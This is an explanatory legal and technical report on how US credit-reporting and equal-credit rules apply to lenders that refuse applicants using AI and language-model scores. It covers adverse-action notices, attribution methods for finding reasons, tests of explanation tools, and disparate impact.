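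The hardest case is a software company that scores applicants for other firms. A lawsuit over hiring software may help settle it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), job seekers sued Eightfold AI on 20 January 2026, alleging that it collects data from online sources, including social media profiles, and sells large employers tools that rank candidates. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs say Eightfold's "Match Score" is a consumer report and that applicants should have had a chance to correct mistakes. The case began in a California state court and now has a federal case number, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

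Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argued that employers build its software into their own systems for internal use, and that the software analyzes information that applicants themselves provide. The two sides therefore disagree about the facts as well as the law. Eightfold resembles a credit bureau if it adds data that it gathered elsewhere, rather than only processing what the employer already has, as a spreadsheet would.

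The National Law Review suggested that the "transactions or experiences" exclusion might protect such tools. That defense seems weak for Eightfold, because the exclusion covers dealings between the consumer and the firm making the report, and job applicants deal with the employer rather than Eightfold. Scraped data would not qualify either.

The case was still open on 1 October, when *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) listed it as a test of whether AI scores trigger duties under the FCRA. If the plaintiffs win, vendors that score borrowers on their own servers would have reason to worry that the Act covers them too, especially if they add outside data. The $4 billion bank would not have this worry, because no separate company supplies its score.

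### What an applicant can see and dispute

An applicant can inspect and correct the records that a reporting agency holds about her, but these rights apply much less to a score that a lender calculates for itself.

| Applicant's right | At a credit bureau | At a lender that runs its own model |
|---|---|---|
| See the information held about her | Yes, on request | No |
| Learn who obtained it | Yes, generally for the past year | No |
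| Get her score | Yes, on request, perhaps for a fee | Possibly, after a refusal that relied on a credit report |
| Dispute errors | Yes | Only in what the lender reports to a bureau |

The U.S. Code's *§ 1681g. Disclosures to consumers* excludes "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors" from a consumer's right to see their file at a credit bureau. A separate right covers a bureau's credit score and up to four key factors that lowered it, plus a fifth if the number of recent credit inquiries also lowered it. Neither right applies to the bank, because it is not a reporting agency.

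The bank might still have to disclose its 21% after refusing an applicant. Under the U.S. Code, a lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit report must disclose the numerical credit score it used, the range of possible scores, and the key factors. The FTC also tells lenders to include the score if they used one. The Act defines a credit score as a number from a statistical tool or modeling system that a lender uses to predict behavior such as default. The bank's 21% fits that definition.

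But the definition has two exclusions. The first covers "any mortgage score or rating of an automated underwriting system" that considers factors beyond credit information, such as the size of the down payment. It is unclear whether the word "mortgage" limits the whole phrase. If it does not, the bank could argue that its model falls outside the definition because it also considers time in a job. The second exclusion covers "any other elements of the underwriting process", which the bank could stretch to include almost anything it calculates.

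Mortgage lenders must give applicants a score even when they approve the loan, but a lender that uses its own model can disclose a credit bureau's score and key factors instead. An applicant could then see a good bureau score and never learn that the lender's model rated her much lower.

Our applicant's three late payments came from the bureau, so if one of them belongs to someone else, she can dispute it there. But suppose the bank's software misread her application form and recorded her five years in her job as five months. That mistake exists only in the text the bank gave its model, and the FCRA gives her no right to see that text or make the bank correct it. She may discover the mistake only if the bank lists her time in the job among its reasons for refusing her.

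## What must a lender tell someone its model has refused?

If the bank refuses our applicant, ECOA requires it to give her its reasons. Because the bank used her credit report, the FCRA also requires it to tell her so and explain how she can check the report. One letter can meet both requirements. According to *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, the ECOA notice makes lending decisions more transparent and protects against discrimination, while the FCRA notice alerts people to negative information they may need to correct.

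Congress amended ECOA in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A federal appeals court reasoned in 1983 that lenders who know they must explain a refusal will be less likely to discriminate. Knowing the reasons also helps people improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake.

### How long the bank has

Under the U.S. Code, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, an application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers.

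A refusal letter must state the decision, the lender's name and address, ECOA's ban on discrimination and the agency that enforces it for that lender. It must also either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send the letter. If the letter doesn't give reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them and the lender has 30 more days to answer. An applicant refused by a model within seconds could therefore wait 120 days for the reasons.

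Some lenders and borrowers come under looser rules. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give the whole notice orally. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing within 60 days.

Applicants who get a worse offer instead of a refusal may also go without reasons. The bank's cut-off is 13% at its ordinary interest rate and 20% at its higher one, so someone with an 18% default probability would be offered the higher rate. ECOA does not entitle him to an explanation if he accepts, but otherwise the bank must send him a refusal notice within 90 days of the offer, unless it already combined one with the offer. The FCRA partly fills this gap. *An Overview of the Credit Score Disclosure Requirements for Risk-Based Pricing Notices*, in Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains that a lender generally must tell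 the borrower when it uses a credit report to set terms materially worse than a substantial share of its customers get. The lender may instead send a credit score disclosure to everyone who applies.

### What counts as a reason

Regulation B requires a lender to state the specific principal reasons for a refusal. The lender may not say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. It therefore cannot just report that its model put the applicant's default probability at 21%, above its 13% cut-off, even though that would be the easiest truthful answer.

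The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It sets no maximum number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that uses a scoring system may list only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out a principal one, such as "age of automobile", even if it would puzzle the applicant.

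The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The bank could write "length of employment" to our applicant. If it had misread her five years as five months, she would probably find that reason odd, but the letter would not show her the mistake.

For scoring systems, the commentary suggests two ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose the bank used a scorecard and our applicant's points were as follows:

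| Factor | Her points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 20 | 38 | 45 |
| Late payments | 15 | 27 | 50 |
| Time in job | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Income | 30 | 28 | 33 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she lost the most points on card balances (18), followed by late payments (12). Compared with all applicants, she lost the most on late payments (35), followed by card balances (25). The bank may use either comparison. Both give the same top three reasons, so the choice matters only if the bank gives fewer than three.

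The commentary accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results. A fine-tuned language model gives only the 21%, with no points to compare, so the bank would need an attribution method, which divides a model's output among its inputs.

When a lender decides by judgment instead of by score, the reasons it gives for a refusal must relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. This wording suits a loan officer but is awkward for an open-weight model that a bank only prompts, because Regulation B would probably class the model as a judgmental system even though no person makes the decision. The lender still has a general duty to describe the factors actually considered.

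Many lenders combine model scores with human judgment. If the bank's model refuses our applicant outright, the reasons the bank gives her must come from the model. If the model approves her and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the bank sends borderline cases to an officer, say those the model scores between 11% and 15%, and the officer refuses one, the reasons must come from both the model and the review.

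A lender may refuse an application as incomplete if the application doesn't contain enough information for a decision. But a language model will return a probability for almost any text, including an application with half the facts missing. If the lender treats such an application as sufficient and refuses it because of the model's result, the lender cannot give "incomplete application" as its reason.

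### The credit report and the score

A bank must give an FCRA notice when it bases a refusal even partly on a credit report. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports*, the bank must give the applicant the credit bureau's name, address and telephone number, and state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. It must also tell her she can get a free copy of her report within 60 days and dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. She gets all this in the first letter, even if the bank gives its ECOA reasons only on request.

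If the bank used a credit score, it must disclose the score, its range, its date, the key factors and who supplied it. The statute's definition of a credit score leaves some doubt about whether the bank's own 21% qualifies. The best guide is the explanation accompanying the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011), a rule published six days before the Federal Reserve's authority passed to the CFPB. The explanation covers proprietary scores, which a lender develops itself or has developed for it.

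The Federal Reserve treats a proprietary score as a credit score, which the lender must disclose, only if all the information it uses comes from a credit bureau. The bank's model also uses time in job from the application form, so the bank would not have to disclose the 21%. LendNova, Wealthsimple's fine-tuned model, used only bureau records. A US lender that used such a model to refuse people would have to disclose the score.

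A lender can therefore take its score out of the disclosure rule by adding one item from the application form. That reading could be challenged, because it appears in the explanation and not in the rule itself. The later overview in Consumer Compliance Outlook says the exclusion covers factors such as the loan-to-value ratio, the down payment and the applicant's financial assets, and time in a job does not closely resemble any of these.

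If the bank also bought a score from the bureau, it must disclose that score unless it played no role in the refusal. The Federal Reserve set a low threshold, so even a minor role counts. If the bank's software includes a bureau score in the text it gives the model, the score is an input to the decision and the bank would have to disclose it.

The key factors behind a bureau score can differ from the reasons for a refusal. The bank's model may have counted our applicant's time in her job against her, but that would not appear among the bureau's key factors if the bureau's score ignored it. Lenders asked the Federal Reserve in 2011 to let them give one list when the two overlapped. It declined, because reasons such as income or employment may be unrelated to the credit score.

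### Two letters to the same applicant

Suppose the bank has found that card balances, late payments and time in job really were the main factors in the 21%. It could write:

> We cannot approve your application of 2 November 2026 for a personal loan of $12,000. Our principal reasons are that your card balances are too high in relation to your credit limits, you have made late payments to other lenders, and you have been in your current job for a short time. We based this decision partly on a report from Example Credit Bureau, PO Box 100, Springfield, telephone 800-555-0100. The bureau did not make the decision and cannot tell you the reasons for it. You have 60 days to ask the bureau for a free copy of your report. If anything in it is wrong or incomplete, you have the right to dispute it with the bureau.

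This letter would satisfy both laws once the bank added its name and address and the standard paragraph on discrimination, which would name the OCC. The third reason is more detailed than it has to be, since "length of employment" would be enough. The letter does not mention AI, which neither ECOA nor the FCRA requires. It also leaves out the 21% score, which is allowed on the Federal Reserve's reading. If the model had used only bureau data, the bank would have to add the score, its date, its range of 0% to 100%, the key factors and the fact that the bank itself produced it.

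Now suppose the bank sent this instead:

> Thank you for applying. We used an AI system to review your application, and your profile did not meet our internal lending standards. Your obligations were also excessive in relation to your income. Factors such as payment history, credit use and employment can affect lending decisions.

Regulation B specifically rejects the phrase about internal standards. The remark about obligations and income is more specific but wrong, because the model reacted to how close her card balances were to their limits, not to how much she owes compared with what she earns. The last sentence touches on all three of the real reasons, but it would be true of any applicant and does not tell her what counted in her case. She also would not learn which bureau supplied the report or that she can dispute it.

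A bank could easily make the mistake about income by relying on the government's sample form. The form lists 23 reasons and has a space for others, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The list includes excessive obligations in relation to income but not high card balances in relation to limits. A lender that uses the form properly is protected, but the CFPB's instructions do not let it tick the closest reason when the real one is missing. The bank should write the real reason in the space or change the form.

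### What the CFPB said about complex models

In two circulars, the CFPB explained how these rules apply to complex models. The circulars were policy statements for the agencies and state officials who enforce consumer finance law, and they did not bind lenders.

The CFPB concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. The agency reasoned that the duty applies to every credit decision, whatever the technology. Under the circular, a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that leaves it unable to give accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own methods is no defense.

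The CFPB noted in an endnote that when a lender uses a separate method to explain a model's decision afterward, the explanation only approximates the model. The lender must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible for some models.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) was about the sample form. It repeated that lenders may not tick the nearest reason, and warned against reasons too vague to reveal the real one. If an algorithm refused someone because of his profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted his income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough either, and the lender might need to name the type of shop or the goods. The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint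 in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit limited credit lines partly because customers used pawn shops and night clubs.

Language models make such cases more likely, because any text the bank gives them can affect their output. If the bank's template included job titles and "bartender" raised the predicted probability of default, the bank would have to give the applicant's occupation as a reason for the refusal.

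### What the withdrawal changed

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars (Federal Register 2025; CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It said that it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back its enforcement, and that nobody had relied on the documents in a way that required it to keep them. It did not criticize the reasoning in either circular. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said that, while it reviewed each document, it would not prioritize enforcement against companies that departed from the withdrawn guidance. It does not appear to have issued any new statement on AI and refusals since.

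Most of what the CFPB had written in the circulars also appears elsewhere:

| The CFPB's position in the circulars | Support that remains |
|---|---|
| Reasons must be specific and accurate | Regulation B and its commentary |
| A lender may not tick the nearest reason on the form | Instructions for the sample forms, in an appendix to Regulation B |
| A lender must disclose factors that would surprise the applicant | The commentary's "age of automobile" example |
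| A vague reason may not stand in for a refused applicant's profession | The general duty to be specific |
| A model's complexity is no defense | Only by inference from the duty to give reasons |
| A lender must check explanations that approximate a model | Only by inference from the commentary's demand for accuracy |

The consumer-law nonprofit NCLC (2025) argues that the withdrawal changed little. The regulation and its commentary went through public notice and comment, so the CFPB cannot easily remove them. Courts interpret the law themselves and can still find a withdrawn document's reasoning persuasive. In 2017 the Supreme Court cited an FTC commentary on the FCRA that the FTC had already withdrawn. NCLC writes for lawyers who represent consumers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound.

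Regulation B requires every creditor to give accurate reasons for a refusal and makes no exception for complicated models, so a bank that cannot give accurate reasons breaks the rule each time it refuses someone. The closest the regulation comes to an exception is its allowance for an "inadvertent error", which covers mechanical, electronic or clerical mistakes that happen despite reasonable precautions. This might cover a printer dropping a line from the letter, but it would not cover a deliberate choice to use a model that the bank cannot explain.

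However, lenders have lost a clear public warning. Before May 2025, a compliance officer at a small bank who doubted a plan to fine-tune a language model could point to a federal agency's statement that the bank must not use a model it could not explain. She now has to make that argument from a regulation that does not mention such models.

The promise of lighter enforcement matters less to the $4 billion bank than to larger ones, because the OCC, not the CFPB, enforces these rules against national banks with $10 billion or less in assets. In July 2025, Federal Reserve examiners also still listed notices with insufficiently specific reasons as a frequent violation, according to Today's General Counsel's *Federal Reserve Highlights Fair Credit Reporting Act Compliance Pitfalls* (2025).

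The loss of the endnote on approximate explanations may matter more. Few lenders would tell a court that they did not know why their model refused someone. A lender is more likely to use an attribution method to list reasons and argue that the list is enough, because the commentary allows various methods for choosing reasons and requires no particular one.

That argument is weaker for a fine-tuned language model, because the contribution of each factor is itself an estimate, which may be wrong. With a scorecard, the lender knows exactly how many points the applicant scored on each factor, and the methods differ only in which average they compare those points with. The commentary still requires the reasons to be accurate, but it contains no test that the bank or an examiner could use to check them.

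## Can a complex model give true reasons for a refusal?

Regulation B requires accurate reasons, so the bank needs a faithful explanation, one that names the factors that produced our applicant's 21%. The bank can find these factors by subtraction if it uses a scorecard, but with a fine-tuned language model it has to run the model repeatedly on altered copies of her application. Different ways of comparing the results can produce different reasons.

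### Where the 21% came from

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe a procedure they developed at the bank Wells Fargo. The lender picks a reference applicant whom it would approve, then divides the gap between the model's predictions for that person and for the refused applicant among the facts on which the two differ.

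Suppose our bank's reference applicant has card balances at 30% of his limits, no late payments and six years in his job, and the model estimates his chance of default at 5%. Our applicant has balances at 82%, three late payments and five months in her job. The bank's software fills its usual template with every combination of the two applicants' details and runs the model on each.

| Facts taken from our applicant's file | Predicted default |
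|---|---|
| None (the reference applicant) | 5% |
| New job | 6% |
| High balances | 9% |
| Late payments | 10% |
| New job and late payments | 11% |
| High balances and late payments | 14% |
| High balances and new job | 16% |
| All three (our applicant) | 21% |

Late payments add 5 points in every case. High balances alone add 4 points and a new job alone adds 1, but together they add 11. The extra 6 points come from the combination, because in this model high balances are much riskier for someone who has just started a job.

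A basic scorecard has no such combinations, so each factor lowers an applicant's score by the same number of points whatever the rest of the file contains. Nair and colleagues show that a factor's contribution is then its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference applicant's. The methods below would all give the same points on such a scorecard, but their results differ for the language model because they treat the 6 extra points differently.

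**Removing one factor at a time.** The bank starts with our applicant's file and replaces one fact at a time with the reference applicant's. Lower balances would take her from 21% to 11%, a drop of 10 points. A longer time in her job would take off 7 points, and a clean payment record 5. These drops add up to 22 points, although the two applicants are only 16 points apart, because the method counts 6 points under both balances and job.

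**Shapley values** come from a method Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. The bank starts with the reference applicant, changes his facts to hers one by one, and records how many points each change adds. It repeats this for every possible order, of which three facts have six, and averages the results. High balances add 4 points in the three orders where they come before the new job and 10 in the three where they come after it, for an average of 7. The new job adds 7 points when it comes after high balances and 1 when it comes before them, for an average of 4. Late payments always add 5, so the total is exactly 16.

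For a factor *i* among *n* factors, the formula is:

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

*S* is a set of other factors that the bank has already changed, |*S*| is the number of factors in it, and *f*(*S*) is the model's prediction after those changes. The sum covers every possible set, including the empty one. The factorial 3! means 3 × 2 × 1, which is 6, and 0! is 1. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*. For balances, the sum is ⅓ × (9 − 5) + ⅙ × (16 − 6) + ⅙ × (14 − 10) + ⅓ × (21 − 11), which is 7.

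Nair and colleagues apply the formula to the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of to *p*. That changes the size of the contributions in this example but not their order.

The bank looks for **the smallest change that would reverse the decision** by bringing our applicant below the 13% cut-off. Lower balances alone would be enough, bringing her to 11%. A clean payment record alone would leave her at 16%, and six years in her job alone would leave her at 14%.

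| Method | Balances | Late payments | Job | Two-reason notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one factor | 10 | 5 | 7 | Balances, job |
| Shapley values | 7 | 5 | 4 | Balances, late payments |
| Smallest change | Reverses refusal | Does not | Does not | Balances only |

This calculation is exact and takes only eight runs of the model. But the number of runs doubles with every added factor, so 20 factors need about a million. Software therefore usually tries only a sample of the possible orders, which makes the contributions estimates. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* used four orders and five reference profiles for 21 factors, which took about 440 runs per loan. A bank can run the model that many times if it explains only refusals.

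### Which reasons belong in the letter

Suppose the bank had misread our applicant's five years in the job as five months. A two-reason letter based on Shapley values would not mention her job, so she would have no reason to suspect the mistake, but a letter based on removing one factor at a time would mention her job. Correcting the mistake would bring her close to approval, at about 14%.

The bank can avoid the problem here by giving all three reasons. It may have to, because changing her time in job would cut her predicted risk by a third, which is hard to dismiss as minor.

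A model with hundreds of inputs does not allow that solution, and the commentary to Regulation B does not explain how to divide a joint effect. The comparisons it suggests assume a scorecard that assigns separate points to each factor. Removing one factor and using Shapley values give the same result when there are no joint effects, so these comparisons give no basis for choosing between the two methods.

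Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, reached a similar conclusion about the Wells Fargo procedure. They point out that a lender does not have to state how much each factor counted, so the rules do not require it to divide up the score as Shapley values do. They also argue that Shapley values sometimes conflict with the purposes of a notice, which include helping people correct errors. In their example, a short credit history and high card use together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the two interacting factors 2 each, so a two-reason notice names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the card use would have lowered the log-odds by 4, more than correcting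 either factor in the notice.

Removing one factor at a time can fail too. If a model adds a penalty when an applicant has either high balances or a new job, an applicant with both would still get the penalty if either factor were removed. The method would therefore give neither factor any weight, even though together they caused the whole penalty.

The commentary's wording therefore allows either of the two-reason lists in the example. The purpose of the notice favors the list that mentions the job, because a mistake in the job information could have worsened our applicant's score by 7 points. The smallest change needed for approval is the most useful thing to tell her, but a letter that mentioned only balances would be harder to defend as complete, since late payments added 5 points regardless of what else was in her file.

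A more accurate letter might give the combination as a reason, such as "high card balances soon after starting a new job". When the combination is counted separately, it accounts for 6 points, late payments for 5, balances alone for 4 and the new job alone for 1. Regulation B does not appear to require each reason to be a single input.

The choice of reference applicant matters as much as the method. Suppose the bank used an approved applicant who also had three late payments but had low balances, a long time in his job and a predicted default rate of 10%. Because both applicants have three late payments, the Shapley value for late payments falls to zero. A two-reason notice would now name balances and time in job, even though the model is the same.

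One comparison the commentary suggests is with people at or just above the cut-off. Shanklin and colleagues also argue for a reference close to the cut-off, since the letter should explain why the applicant fell short, not how she differs from an ideal customer. The illustration by Nair and colleagues uses a reference applicant far from the cut-off, with a predicted default rate of 1.6% against a cut-off of 25%. But a distant reference is not clearly unlawful, because the commentary also allows a comparison with the average of all applicants.

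This leaves lenders some room to choose convenient reasons. A bank that wanted to avoid mentioning a factor could try several references until that factor dropped off the list. An examiner could reasonably ask whether the bank chose its method and reference before it saw the results.

### Tests of explanation tools

The best evidence on commercial tools comes from FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group whose funders for this project included Mastercard's philanthropic center and JPMorgan Chase. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner, Stark and colleagues trained credit models on records from a US credit bureau from 2009 to 2017. The models ranged from a logistic regression to neural networks and boosted trees with hundreds of inputs. The researchers treated 3,000 applicants with a predicted default rate above 10% as refused. Five companies' tools and four free ones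 then picked the four factors that did most to cause each refusal.

Most of the tools used SHAP or LIME. SHAP is widely used software that estimates Shapley values, usually by comparing the applicant with a sample of applicants instead of a single reference. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results.

Nobody knows the true reasons behind a complex model's decisions on real data, so the researchers tested the tools indirectly. For each refused applicant, they found the person most similar on the four named factors and checked whether the model accepted that person. If it did, something other than the four factors must have mattered. They also changed the four factors, mostly in the applicant's favor, and counted how many refusals became approvals. As a baseline, they ran both tests with four randomly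 chosen factors.

| Source of the four factors | Look-alikes accepted, complex models | Refusals reversed, complex models | Look-alikes accepted, logistic regression | Refusals reversed, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, harmful factors only | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

For complex models, the best tools did far better than chance, while LIME did only slightly better than chance. Small choices in the setup also affected the results. Two of the SHAP tools ranked factors by the size of their effect regardless of direction, so they could list a factor that had counted in the applicant's favor. With one of these two tools, the model accepted 24% of the look-alikes.

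The look-alike test is somewhat lenient. People who match on four factors tend to match on related ones too, so a low acceptance rate shows that the model usually refuses people who share those four factors, without showing that those exact inputs drove the decision.

Even with the best tool, changing the four factors it identified reversed only 15% of the complex models' refusals, partly because each of several hundred inputs had a small effect and partly because some applicants were far above the cut-off. A letter can therefore give four accurate reasons that explain only a small part of a refusal, and an applicant who fixed all four would usually be refused again.

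Good tools also identified different factors for the same applicant. On the complex models, two SHAP tools had on average only 1.3 of their four factors in common, compared with 2.4 on the logistic regression. Some of the differences were trivial, such as when one tool listed 30-day late payments and another listed 60-day ones. Grouping such inputs into broader categories raised the overlap, but by less than one factor on average.

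Lenders need to group related inputs to give applicants distinct reasons for a refusal. In an example from Nair and colleagues, one refused applicant had overdue accounts and a short credit history. When the researchers scored each input separately, the two largest contributions were the number of accounts at least 30 days late and the total amount overdue, which an applicant would see as the same reason twice. When they combined related inputs, overdue accounts came first and credit history second. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a weakness of the combined figures. A large contribution from card use does not show whether the problem is a high balance or a low credit limit, although an applicant would deal with each differently.

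FinRegLab did not test language models, and its researchers could not check the wording of the final reasons because the credit bureau required them to hide some input names from the companies. The results support using a well-chosen SHAP tool for boosted trees. For the $4 billion bank's model, they are only a reason to think a similar test is worth running.

### Asking a language model for the reasons

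If the bank asked the model why it refused our applicant, the model would produce a fluent explanation, but nothing in the way the model works guarantees that the explanation would be correct. The 21% came from the probabilities of YES and NO, and the model would write its explanation afterward in a separate calculation.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* is the closest test of whether a model's stated reasons are true. The researchers asked three open-weight models that had not been fine-tuned whether each factor helped or hurt a borrower's chances of repaying. They then used SHAP on 250 loans to estimate how each factor actually affected the models' predictions. The models' answers often matched the SHAP estimates. However, Google's Gemma answered that a high debt-to-income ratio hurts a borrower's chances, while the SHAP values suggested that high ratios raised the chance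 of repayment it predicted.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the models' explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP, but the detailed comparison covers only two factors. The questions were also about factors in general, not individual loans. A model could correctly describe how debt usually affects lending and still give the wrong reasons for a particular refusal.

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026), Geng, Liu and colleagues tested whether a language model can explain another model's decisions. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on 39,239 LendingClub loans, using 24 input factors. For about 500 loans per credit model, they gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the borrower's details and the predicted probability of default, and asked each for the four factors that mattered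 most.

On average, the language models found between 6% and 23% of the right factors. Picking four of the 24 factors at random would find about 17%, so some models did worse than chance. In nearly 3,000 attempts, none named all four. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the range to between 18% and 52%. Newer models might do better, but they would still be guessing, because a borrower's details do not show how another model weighs them.

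The language models did much better when Geng and colleagues gave them the correct ranking and asked them only to copy it. In 3,000 outputs they made one mistake, writing "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years" in the name of a factor. A lender could therefore use an attribution method to find the reasons and a language model only to format them.

Having a language model write the reasons in its own words is riskier than copying them from a list. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, combined SHAP and LIME scores and had phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, turn the top factors into a short explanation. They closely checked the case of a 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model gave him a 94% chance of default, mainly because of the size of the loan. The explanation left out the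 loan size and gave his age, income and venture plans as the reasons, although all three had slightly lowered his predicted risk.

That is one failure by a small and fairly old model, so it does not show how often such errors happen. Pratama and Tseng suggest three automatic checks that would have caught it: every factor in the text must be on the list the model received, the text must give the right direction for each, and it must include the largest one. If a text fails, the lender sends a standard one instead. For a letter with three or four reasons, a lender could skip the language model and use an approved sentence for each factor.

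When an agent writes notes before it decides, the notes can influence the decision. The lender can test this by deleting or altering a line of the notes and checking whether the outcome changes. If the agent refuses the applicant no matter what the notes contain, the lender should not give them as its reasons for the refusal.

### Models that are easier to explain

Lenders can also avoid the problem by choosing a model whose reasons they can read directly, such as a basic scorecard or one that adds a few combinations of factors as separate terms. For example, one term could represent the extra risk from having both high balances and a new job, and the bank could then name that combination in its letter. The bank would still have to choose a reference applicant, but it would no longer have to estimate what each factor contributed.

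A lender can also restrict how a more complex model uses its inputs. Nair and colleagues trained a neural network that could never lower an applicant's predicted risk because of an extra late payment, and applied similar limits to five other inputs. This rules out some reasons that would make no sense to an applicant. On simulated data, the restricted network reached an AUC of 0.797 on new cases, compared with 0.787 for an unrestricted one, so the limits did not reduce accuracy.

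A simpler model can, however, refuse more people who would have repaid. Pratama and Tseng tested several models on 6,517 loan applications, of which 5,095 ended in repayment. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.866 and XGBoost 0.936. At the cut-offs they chose, logistic regression would have refused 570 of the people who repaid, and XGBoost 22. A proper scorecard might close part of that gap, because they do not describe sorting the inputs into bins, as a scorecard does. The difference in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* was less than half a point. A lender has to measure the gap on its own loans.

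Zest AI (2025), which took part in FinRegLab's tests, argues that lenders do not need so-called interpretable models. It blames established firms for promoting them and says its own method gives accurate reasons for the decisions of complex ones. FinRegLab's results give this some support, since the best tools worked about as well on complex models as on simple ones. But Zest AI sells complex models, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

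The accuracy argument is much weaker for language models. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, boosted trees reached an AUC of 0.73, while the three language models reached between 0.61 and 0.67. Fine-tuned language models also did worse than conventional models in the LendNova and V4FinBench tests. A language model that scores ordinary application data is therefore likely to be both harder to explain and less accurate than boosted trees.

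Language models are more useful for reading documents than for scoring applicants. The bank could have one read payslips, bank statements and letters from employers and fill in a short form with facts such as "job start date: 3 June 2026". A scorecard would then turn the form into a score and supply exact reasons for any refusal. Staff could check each fact against the document it came from. They could not check a predicted probability of 21% this way, because no document contains the right answer.

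Under this arrangement, the language model could still misread something, and the scorecard's reasons would then be exact but based on a wrong fact. The bank could reduce this risk by showing the applicant the completed form before deciding.

The form also has to be limited to facts that someone can check. If the bank let the language model fill in "employment stability: low", the scorecard would still produce a list of points, but one of the reasons would be a judgment the bank could not explain. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025), a research review, found that SHAP and LIME were the most common ways to explain credit language models after the fact. The bank would need those tools again for the language model's part of the decision.

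## Is a model that refuses one group more often still unlawful?

Our applicant can learn from her letter why the bank refused her, but not whether its model refuses women or Black applicants more often than other people. Until 21 July 2026, such a gap could count as discrimination under Regulation B even if nobody at the bank intended it. The CFPB has since removed that test, so liability under the federal rules now depends on whether the lender meant to discriminate for most loans, with home loans the main exception.

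ECOA prohibits discrimination based on race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or have used their rights under consumer credit law.

### Treatment and impact

A lender commits disparate treatment when it treats someone differently because of a protected characteristic. A bank that gave its model each borrower's sex as an input would do this, even if men and women in its 60,000 past loans had defaulted at different rates. ECOA makes a limited exception for age, but none for accurate predictions based on sex or race. A lender can also discriminate through a proxy, an input that stands in for the characteristic. If the bank added ZIP codes to its template because it wanted fewer Black borrowers, that would be disparate treatment even though ZIP code is not itself a protected characteristic.

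Disparate impact does not require such a motive. The idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma and minimum test scores for jobs that did not need them. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white workers. The Federal Reserve, which wrote Regulation B at the time, applied the idea to credit in 1977 and called it the "effects test".

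Suppose again that the bank's model refuses 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 450 of 1,000 Black applicants. A court would have worked through three steps:

1. **Does the practice fall more heavily on a protected group?** The model refuses 45% of Black applicants and 30% of white ones, so the answer is probably yes.
2. **Does it meet a legitimate business need?** The bank would show that people above its cut-off default much more often than people below it.
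3. **Could the lender meet that need as well with a smaller gap?** Suppose that a version without time in job ranked borrowers just as accurately and refused 300 white and 380 Black applicants. The bank's original model would then fail the test.

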